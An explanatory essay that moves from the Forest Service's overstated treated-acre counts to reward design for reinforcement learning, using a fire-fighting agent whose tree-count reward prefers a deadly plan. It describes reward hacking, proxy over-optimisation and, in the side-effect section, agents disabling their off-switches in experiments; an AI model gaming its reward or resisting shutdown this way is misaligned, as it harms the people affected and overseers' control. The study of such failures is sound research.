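NBC News searched the agency's public records for treatments in the same project with identical outlines on the map. It estimated that the Forest Service had overstated the land treated over 15 years by about 21% nationally and 30% in California. The reported total was about 40 million acres, so the actual area would be around 32 or 33 million. These figures are uncertain because an outline shows where work might take place, and crews may treat only part of it.

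The Forest Service replied that total acres measure the amount of work, and that it must plan and fund each step separately. That is a reasonable way to count work, since burning a pile takes labour even if another crew has already thinned the same land, but it doesn't measure how much land was made safer. The agency said it had other measures for that, although several employees told NBC News that total acres remained the main measure of performance.

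Auditors had complained about the totals for two decades. In 2003, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the annual reports gave "misleading information" on progress. GAO's *Wildland Fire Management* explains that the reports combined land that needed several years of treatment with land where crews were only keeping the risk low. GAO recommended reporting the two groups separately.

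A 2016 audit by the Inspector General found that the Forest Service had overstated its treated acres by about 2.8%, reporting 3,703,848 when the true figure was 3,600,389 (USDA Office of Inspector General, *Prior OIG Audits Relevant to FS' Infrastructure Funding*, 2022). NBC's figure of 21% may be higher because the definitions differed. Crews near Big Bear Lake did real work at every step, so an auditor checking whether the reported work was done might have accepted all 744 acres.

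The Inspector General also recommended counting an acre only after crews had finished the whole project and the land had reached the desired condition. The USDA Office of Inspector General's *Final Action Verification for Audit of Forest Service Wildland Fire Activities* (2019) records that the Forest Service supplied a document with new measures and that the auditors agreed to close the recommendation. They reviewed the paperwork but did not visit sites or test whether the change had worked. Three years later, NBC News found that the repeated counting had continued.

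There is little sign that anyone invented acres, and NBC's analysis relied on the agency's own records. The acre count measured work done, but people used it as a measure of protected land. The difference still matters for planning. GAO's *Wildland Fire* (2019) estimated that about 100 million acres of federal land were at high risk, of which agencies treated about three million in the 2018 fiscal year. At that pace, one round of treatment would take over 30 years, and longer if the three million included repeat treatments of the same land.

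### Easy acres and important ones

Even if agencies counted each acre only once, treating some acres would prevent more damage than treating others. Suppose treatment costs $200 an acre on remote land and $2,000 an acre beside a town. With $1 million, an agency can treat 5,000 remote acres or 500 acres beside the town. If treating an acre beside the town prevents 20 times as much damage, treating those 500 acres prevents twice as much damage in total, but an agency that wants to report a high count will choose the remote land.

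*Blast from the Past* (2022), a post on a forest-policy blog, reprints an older warning that field offices judged by acres have a reason to choose the easiest and cheapest land over riskier places that cost more to treat. Targets for selling timber can have a similar effect by drawing work towards places with valuable wood.

In the first year of a ten-year programme that began in 2022, the Forest Service fell behind in several priority forests while exceeding its goals elsewhere, according to Associated Press reporting carried by KQED. It also passed over some highly threatened communities to work in safer areas. This is consistent with targets having caused the choices, but doesn't prove it. Crews may instead have gone where they had permits, staff or suitable weather.

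The 2024 inspection found a similar pattern in how the agency chose its first ten landscapes from 29 proposals. High-risk areas made up only 17% of one chosen landscape, but between 52% and 100% of some rejected ones. The number of acres a project proposed to treat was one of the selection criteria, along with cost and "perceived readiness". The USDA Office of Inspector General said the Forest Service might have had acceptable reasons for its choices, but had not fully documented them.

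Some of the reported acres did not require any clearing by crews. The official totals on Forests and Rangelands, a federal website, include wildfire from the 2013 fiscal year onwards, according to the accompanying notes. Counting wildfire can make sense because a mild one may reduce fuel as well as a planned burn does. But it also means that the total can rise without more work by the agency, and a reader needs to know how the fires affected the forest.

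A bill called the ACRES Act would require the agencies to publish a yearly report that counts each acre only once. The House of Representatives passed it in January 2025, and FastDemocracy's *ACRES Act* (2025) records that a Senate committee approved it in March 2026. The report would make it harder to mistake repeated work for work on new land, but the timing of the count would still affect incentives. If the land near Big Bear Lake were counted after the first trees were cut, returning to burn the piles would add nothing to the total. The Inspector General recommended counting land only at the end, but then five years of work would add nothing until the last pile was burned.

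### The next fire

A planting campaign faces a similar delay, because it can count seedlings on planting day but a forest takes years to grow. Suppose one campaign plants a million seedlings and loses 10% of the survivors each year, while another plants 500,000, tends them and loses only 3% a year. After ten years, the first has about 349,000 trees and the second about 369,000. A count on planting day makes the first look twice as successful, even if both campaigns report honestly.

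The fire-fighting agent's reward leaves out the years after the fire. Suppose a mild fire starts in a forest of 100 trees, with no houses nearby. If crews put it out at once, 98 trees survive. If they let it burn under supervision, 85 survive, but the fire clears much of the fuel. Twenty years later, another fire arrives in hot, windy weather. It kills 60 trees if crews put out the first fire, because more fuel remains, and 20 if they let it burn. Ignoring new growth, the forest has 38 trees left in the first case and 65 in the second.

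An agent whose reward is the tree count when the first fire ends earns 98 for putting the fire out and 85 for letting it burn, so it will put the fire out.

Even over the longer period, letting the first fire burn saves more trees only if the chance of a second fire is above about one in three. With a 20% chance, the forest would have on average 86 trees after early suppression and 81 after the mild burn. A designer would therefore need a good estimate of how likely future fires are, as well as a longer simulation like the one McGregor and colleagues used to find policies that let some fires burn.

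The designer would also have to reconsider discounting. Suppose the second fire is certain to come twenty years after the first, and the agent receives the tree count after each fire. With a discount factor of 0.99 per year, the second count keeps about 82% of its value, so letting the first fire burn returns 138 and putting it out returns 129. But an agent that directs crews might act every hour. With a discount factor of 0.99 per hour, the second count, about 175,000 hours away, is worth almost nothing. The agent would put out the mild first fire even though its reward included the count after the second.

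## Tested ways to check and repair a reward function

A designer can find many faults in a reward function before training an agent by imagining a few outcomes and calculating the reward for each. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* lists eight checks for reward functions, two of which work this way. Its examples come from 19 published studies of self-driving cars.

One check is whether a reward function ranks two outcomes the way nearly everyone would. Researchers compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. They could calculate both scores for nine of the reward functions, and seven of those gave the crash the higher score.

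The tree count fails the same check. Almost anyone would prefer plan B, the firebreak in which no one dies, to plan D, the frontal attack in which four people die, but plan D scores 82 and plan B scores 40.

A related check measures how much risk a reward allows. It finds the chance of success, p, at which a gamble scores the same as a safe choice:

score of safe choice = p × score of success + (1 − p) × score of failure

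In the fire example, the safe choice could be plan B. Suppose a riskier plan saves 70 trees and everyone's life if it works, but ends like plan A if it fails, with 30 trees left and two villagers dead. An agent that maximises the tree count would take this gamble whenever the chance of success is above 25%, so it would accept almost a 75% chance of killing two people. Under the damage score, the chance of success would have to be above 87.5%.

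All nine driving rewards scored driving above staying parked, the safe choice, even for a car that crashed more often than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American. The strictest did so for a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as those teenagers. The estimate for drunk teenagers is rough, and one of the nine rewards came from a racing game.

One defence of small crash penalties is that an untrained agent may learn never to move if the penalty is large. The paper suggests giving the agent a good starting policy, or raising the penalty to its proper size as the driving improves. Either method might also help a firefighting agent that keeps its crews at home to avoid the penalty for losing them.

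Passing these checks is weaker evidence than failing them, because they test only outcomes somebody thought of. The tree count, for example, passes if the designer compares only plans A and B. The checks seem to have had limited effect on practice. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a later survey of driving rewards, found that researchers often formulated the terms badly and did not standardise them.

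### Comparing a reward's ranking with a person's

A designer can go further by comparing many pairs of outcomes and summarising the result in one number. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, call theirs the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks some outcomes, the designer computes how the reward ranks them, and the coefficient measures how well the two rankings agree:

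coefficient = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs that only the reward scores as equal, and Y is the number that only the person judges equal. The coefficient is 1 for perfect agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

Suppose the person ranks plans A to D by the damage score. The tree count agrees with this ranking on the three pairs that include plan A and disagrees on the other three, so its coefficient is 0.

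| Reward | Plans, best first | Coefficient | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage score | B, C, D, A | 1 | B |
| Fewest civilian deaths | B, C and D tied, A | 0.91 | B |
| Damage score without crew deaths | B, D, C, A | 0.67 | B |
| Damage score with a civilian weight of 20 | C, B, D, A | 0.67 | C |
| Tree count | D, C, B, A | 0 | D |

Two of these rewards have the same coefficient, but one leads a fully trained agent to the best plan and the other to a plan that kills a villager. A mistake at the top of the ranking lowers the coefficient as much as one further down. Muslimani and colleagues want a measure that covers the whole ranking because an agent that learns on the job also uses poorer policies along the way. A designer who cares mainly about the final policy should check which pairs are in the wrong order as well as the coefficient.

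To test the coefficient, Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 people with reinforcement learning experience to choose between pairs of rewards for the food-and-water task, on which many of Booth and colleagues' experts had failed. They saw a ranking of 12 sample runs and tried to pick the reward that matched it better. They picked the reward that trained better agents in 65% of choices without the coefficient and 93% with it. The ranking came from the task's own measure of success, so it was more consistent than a real person's might be. The researchers also did not count the time needed to rank the runs.

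Writing a reward function is harder than choosing between two. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), Muslimani, Du and colleagues asked 11 practitioners to set eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft should land between two flags. Six of them saw the coefficient after every change and five did not. Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time when the practitioners had seen the coefficient and 20% of the time when they had not.

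The groups were very small. For the five participants without the coefficient, the reported average and standard error are consistent with one person whose agents always succeeded and four whose agents always failed. The coefficient saved little work, since participants who saw it changed their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for the others. Even with the coefficient, the new rewards led to a success rate well below the 100% reached with the environment's default reward.

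The result also depends on which outcomes the person ranks. If the sample contained only plans A and B, the tree count would get a perfect coefficient of 1. Muslimani and colleagues recommend sampling different kinds of runs, for example by partly training agents on several different rewards. In the fire example, one of those agents should be trained on the tree count, because that agent might find plan D.

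### Shaping rewards that cancel out

Of the 19 driving studies, 13 used shaping rewards for behaviour that usually goes with good driving, such as staying near the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. The researchers examined eight of the 13 closely, and none of those eight studies separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed whether the shaping was safe.

Ng, Harada and Russell found a form of shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged. The designer assigns every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. When the world moves from state s to state s′, the agent receives an extra

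F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Each potential appears twice over an episode, once with a plus sign when the agent enters the state and once with a minus sign when it leaves, and the two cancel. For an episode of T steps, *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) writes the discounted total as

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the potential is zero whenever an episode ends, only −Φ(s₀) remains. That term depends only on the starting state, so it changes every policy's return by the same amount and doesn't affect their ranking.

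For a fire agent, the potential could be minus the number of burning trees. Without discounting, the agent earns 4 points if a fire starts with four burning trees and goes out at once. If the fire first grows to 30 trees, the agent loses 26 points and then gains 30, again 4 in total. A reward of one point per extinguished tree would give 4 points in the first case and 30 in the second, so this form of shaping removes the incentive to wait.

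Discounting does not change the total, provided that the formula uses the same discount factor as the agent. With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent in the growing fire loses 25.7 points and then gains 30, which is worth 29.7 because it arrives one step later, so the total is 4. However, the agent also gains 0.3 points per step as long as 30 trees keep burning. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that single steps around a cycle can carry positive shaping rewards even though the method prevents the circling bicycle failure.

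The rule about the end of an episode is easy to get wrong. If the simulation stops after 100 steps with 30 trees still burning, and the designer leaves the potential at −30, the shaping total is about −7 instead of 4. A penalty for leaving trees on fire might be useful, but it changes the objective, so the guarantee no longer holds.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that this is the only form that is safe in every environment. Other extra rewards may be harmless in a particular task, but the designer would have to show that. The problem also arises when language models write the rewards. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) explains that its generated rewards lack this guarantee, and that bonuses given at every step can favour agents that delay the end of an episode.

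The guarantee covers only the shaping reward. That reward also totals 4 points if the fire burns the whole forest and dies for lack of fuel, since no trees are burning at the end. Any difference in reward between this outcome and putting the fire out must therefore come from the base reward. If the base reward is the tree count, shaping adds 4 points to each of plans A to D, and plan D still scores highest by the same margin.

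Shaping can also slow learning without changing the best policy. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* gives an example from a small navigation task with lava, where the potential rises as the agent gets closer to the goal. Reaching the goal and dying in the lava give the same total shaping reward. But halfway to the goal, a step into lava immediately gives a shaping reward of 0.5 because it ends the episode, while the best step towards the goal gives about 0.12. An agent that has not yet learned the value of the goal could be drawn to the lava. The speed of learning therefore depends on the potential, as *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also points out.

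### Reading the reward as evidence

Checks and shaping still rely on the designer to notice that the base reward is wrong. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) propose in *Inverse Reward Design* that the agent itself should allow for this mistake. The agent treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants in the situations the designer had in mind when writing it.

Suppose a designer writes a reward function that counts preserved trees while thinking of fires in uninhabited forest. In those fires, a reward for trees alone and a reward that also penalises civilian deaths would lead to the same behaviour. The designer could have meant either, so we can't infer from the tree count how much a villager's life is worth.

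The method formalizes this with Bayes' rule. It assumes that the chance of a designer writing a particular reward grows exponentially with how well an agent trained on that reward would score on the true objective in the designer's test situations. The agent uses this assumption to calculate how likely each possible true objective is, then chooses the plan with the best worst-case score across the likely objectives.

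If the agent is uncertain whether the designer meant the tree count or the full damage score, it compares each plan's worst case.

| Plan | Loss if only trees matter | Loss under the damage score | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 270 | 270 |
| B | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| C | 30 | 130 | 130 |
| D | 18 | 178 | 178 |

The agent chooses plan B, even though its written reward favours plan D. If it averaged the two objectives instead, it would choose plan B only when it gave the damage score a probability above 30%.

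Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea on grid maps where a robot was supposed to reach a target and stay off the grass. The designer's map contained only dirt, grass and the target, but about 5% of the test map was lava, which the written reward did not cover. A robot that followed the reward literally often drove through the lava, while the cautious robot reliably avoided it when its sensors identified each type of terrain. In a harder version, the robot had no lava sensor, only 50 raw measurements for each cell. The method still helped, but much less when the robot first classified every cell as dirt, grass or target, because it could misclassify lava as the target.

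The worst-case rule needs a reference point. Adding a constant to a reward normally changes nothing, but under this rule it can change which objective looks worst for a plan. In tests by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, comparing each plan with typical behaviour on the designer's map worked best, though they expect the right reference point to vary.

A cautious agent also avoids unfamiliar things that are good. The robot would drive around a pot of gold, and a fire agent might refuse to use a new retardant that would save the village. The agent can also draw the wrong conclusion if the designer is careless. If the designer's test fires included villages but the reward still counted only trees, the agent would take this as evidence that the designer did not care about the villagers.

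The true objective must also be among those the agent considers. The original method considers only weighted sums of measured quantities, so an agent whose measurements carry no information about people cannot infer that people matter. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) allows any set of possible objectives for which the agent can do the Bayesian calculation, but someone still has to supply that set.

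### Penalties for side effects

*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) describes another approach, which penalises the agent for changing how well it could pursue other goals, without guessing what the designer meant. Breaking a machine, for example, interferes with every goal that needs the machine, and the designer's true goal may be one of them.

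The designer supplies some auxiliary rewards, which can be random. For each one, Qᵢ(s, a) is the best return the agent could still get if it took action a now and pursued that reward afterwards. The penalty compares this with doing nothing, written ∅, for one step:

penalty = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

The method divides this penalty by the total return available if the agent does nothing. The agent then receives its ordinary reward minus λ times the scaled penalty. A larger λ makes the agent more conservative.

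Turner and colleagues tried the method in five small grid worlds. The agent had to avoid pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on the conveyor belt that would destroy it, and blocking a pallet unrelated to its task. An ordinary agent failed the first three tests. An agent with the penalty and an accurate model of its world passed all five, although it was given no information about crates or people beyond what the random rewards captured. Five random rewards were enough to pass the crate test.

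*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) uses SafeLife, a much larger set of randomly generated worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die by fixed rules. With a single random auxiliary reward, the agent completed its tasks and avoided many side effects, with a modest loss in performance.

This penalty would probably make a tree-counting agent less likely to choose plan D, the frontal attack. Losing three crew members reduces what the agent can do for almost any other goal, so the penalty would be large. But it would also discourage the firebreak in plan B.

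The one-step comparison counts the loss of the felled trees but almost none of the benefit, which comes later. If the crews wait one step before cutting, they can usually still finish the firebreak in time, so waiting hardly reduces the agent's ability to save the village. The off-switch test had the same problem. An agent without a model of its world could have waited one step and still had time to disable the switch, so the penalty for disabling it immediately was too small to stop the agent.

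The agent with a model passed that test by looking nine steps ahead. In the firebreak case, however, an agent that looks further ahead would be penalised for saving the village. The village survives if the crews cut the firebreak but burns if they do nothing throughout the fire. The penalty counts that large difference because it counts changes in either direction.

Turner and colleagues tested the obvious repair, penalising only losses, but the agent disabled its off-switch because staying switched on increases its ability to pursue other goals. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) keeps the penalty on absolute change for a similar reason. A designer could make λ small enough for the firebreak to be worthwhile, but the penalty would then do less to prevent other damage. In the vase test, the agent with the penalty did stop a harmful process by rescuing the vase before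 it broke. However, it received ordinary reward directly for the rescue, whereas the tree count gives no reward for saving the village.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

Instead of comparing the agent with doing nothing, a designer can compare it with people who already do the job tolerably well. Laidlaw and colleagues, who define reward hacking by comparison with such a base policy, subtract a penalty for leaving it. The agent maximises

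proxy return − λ√χ², with λ = σ√(1 − r²)

Here r is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the base policy, and σ is the standard deviation of the proxy. The χ² divergence measures how far the agent's behaviour has moved from the base policy. It equals the ratio of how often the agent does something to how often the base policy does it, averaged over the agent's behaviour, minus 1.

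The fire brigade from the worked example did nothing in five fires out of ten, cut the firebreak in four and defended the dense stand in one. If we treat each fire as a single choice of plan, r is 0.53, σ is 11.7 trees and λ is about 9.9. The brigade never used plan D, so the ratio for that plan is infinite and the penalty rules it out. The agent does best by choosing plan C about two-thirds of the time and plan B otherwise. Its average damage is about 107, compared with 172 for the brigade and 178 for an agent with no penalty.

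Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on the true improvement. If both gains are in standard deviations under the base policy, then

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r

For the brigade, this guarantees that damage falls by at least 47 points, and it actually falls by 65. The result is still much worse than choosing plan B every time, which would reduce damage to 60. The penalty would also have ruled out plan B if the brigade had never cut a firebreak.

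In a task with many steps, the designer must decide how to compare the agent with the base policy. Developers of language models usually compare how likely the two are to take each action in the same situation. Laidlaw and colleagues compare how often each situation occurs under the two policies. In their blood-sugar simulator, an agent that gave slightly less insulin each time stayed close to the base policy in its actions but led the patient to dangerous glucose levels. A fire agent that always sent its crews a few minutes late could similarly end up with fires far larger than any the brigade had faced.

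Laidlaw and colleagues tested both kinds of penalty in the traffic, epidemic and blood-sugar simulators, a language-model task, and a grid where a robot waters tomatoes. The table shows the median true reward over five training runs for the best version of each kind. Higher is better, and the traffic and blood-sugar figures are in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | Epidemic | Blood sugar | Language model | Tomatoes |
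|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Proxy, penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.94 | 6.33 |
| Proxy, penalty on situations | −1.15 | −10.24 | −47.6 | same as actions | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not tested | 8.54 |

Both penalties prevented the worst results everywhere, but in the epidemic and blood-sugar simulators, the penalty on actions did not meaningfully improve on the base policy. The penalty on situations closed about 85% of the gap between the base policy and training on the true reward in the traffic and blood-sugar simulators, but only about 20% in the epidemic simulator. The two penalties are equivalent for a language model that gives a single answer, because it makes only one choice.

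These figures are somewhat optimistic, because Laidlaw and colleagues tried several penalty strengths and reported the result that scored best on the true reward. A designer who cannot compute the true reward would have to set λ by the formula, which requires an estimate of r.

The most common penalty for language models uses KL divergence, which grows with the logarithm of the ratio of frequencies and so penalises rare, extreme behaviour only lightly. Suppose a software fault adds 100,000 trees to the count in one fire in a million, and an agent learns to trigger it in one fire in a thousand. Its average count rises by about 100 trees, but the KL divergence is only about 0.006, while the χ² divergence is about 1. Kwa and colleagues' main theorem in *Catastrophic Goodhart* shows that if the proxy's error is heavy-tailed, some policies earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward with an arbitrarily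 small KL divergence from the reference policy, while gaining almost no true value.

### Adding terms and setting limits

The most direct way to repair the tree count is to add the losses it omits, as the damage score does. But each added loss needs a weight, and the weight that worked for 100 trees failed for 1,000.

A designer can avoid choosing a weight for the penalty on deaths by setting a ceiling on expected deaths and having the agent maximise the tree count within it. *IR³* (2026), which applies this idea to language models, describes a penalty multiplier that rises when the harmful quantity exceeds the ceiling and falls when the quantity is under control.

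Suppose the limit is 0.1 expected civilian deaths per fire. Among plans A to D and random mixes of them, the agent does best by choosing plan B 90% of the time and plan D 10%. The multiplier settles at 42 trees per civilian, the weight at which plans B and D score the same. With ten times as many trees it would settle at 420, so under a limit the multiplier adjusts to the size of the forest, unlike a fixed weight.

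However, the agent uses the whole allowance. On average, it gains 4.2 trees and loses 0.1 civilians and 0.3 crew members, because the ceiling covers only civilians. If the ceiling covered all deaths, the agent would use plan C instead of plan D for the risky 10%. A ceiling of zero makes the agent choose plan B every time in this example, but in a real fire every plan may carry some risk, including doing nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues object that such constraints only shift the difficulty from writing the reward to writing the limits.

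### Learning the reward from people

People who cannot write down what they want may still be able to say which of two fires went better. A program can learn a reward from many such comparisons. In the usual method, the chance that a person prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 is

e^(r₁) / (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂))

where r₁ and r₂ are the total learned rewards of the two outcomes. Training adjusts the reward function until these chances fit the answers that people gave.

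Muslimani and colleagues also tested a version of this in 2026, using a training rule based on their coefficient. The rule learned a Lunar Lander reward from 148 comparisons by one person, and agents trained on that reward landed on the pad 70% of the time. The usual method achieved 50%, but the difference could be due to chance. In Hopper, where a simulated one-legged robot learns to move, both methods learned rewards from thousands of human judgements. Agents trained on those rewards earned returns of about 1,000 with either method, compared with about 2,500 for agents trained on the true reward.

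The training rule can matter a great deal even when the comparisons are the same. In the racing game Gran Turismo 7, Muslimani and colleagues labelled pairs of laps by which was faster. The usual rule learned a weight of 0.5 for progress along the track, while the new rule learned 7.0. The usual rule's weight was lower because a few comparisons that it could not fit cancelled out the rest. The agents' lap times were about 278 seconds with the usual rule and 271 seconds with the new one.

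An agent can over-optimise a learned reward just like a written one. The best-known evidence comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, which used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges so that it could measure true quality exactly. As the language model moved away from its starting point, the gold score first rose and then fell. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) gives the curve as

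gain = d(α − β log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and α and β depend on the size of the reward model and its training data. Setting the slope to zero shows that the gain peaks at about 37% of the distance d at which it would be gone entirely. In terms of KL divergence, if the gain would be gone at 100, it peaks at about 14.

The 2024 paper found the same rise and fall in methods that train directly on human comparisons, without a separate reward model. It measured quality by another language model's judgements. Correcting for answer length, which models often exploit, did not prevent the fall and may have made it worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) adds that the original experiments varied the number of comparisons but revealed no clear law for its effect, so it is hard to predict how many more comparisons a designer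 would need to optimise safely for longer.

Laidlaw and colleagues used a larger reward model as the true reward, or gold model, in their language-model task. They did not train an agent on it because they found that enough optimisation could exploit that model too.

A designer can also combine a hand-written reward with a learned one. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* starts from a hand-written proxy and uses people's comparisons to correct it, which should need less data than learning a reward from scratch. For the fire agent, this would mean keeping the tree count and learning how much to subtract for deaths and burnt houses.

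The judges would need to see those losses. If they compared fires using only maps of the burnt area, they would rank plan D above plan B, and the correction would barely change the tree count.
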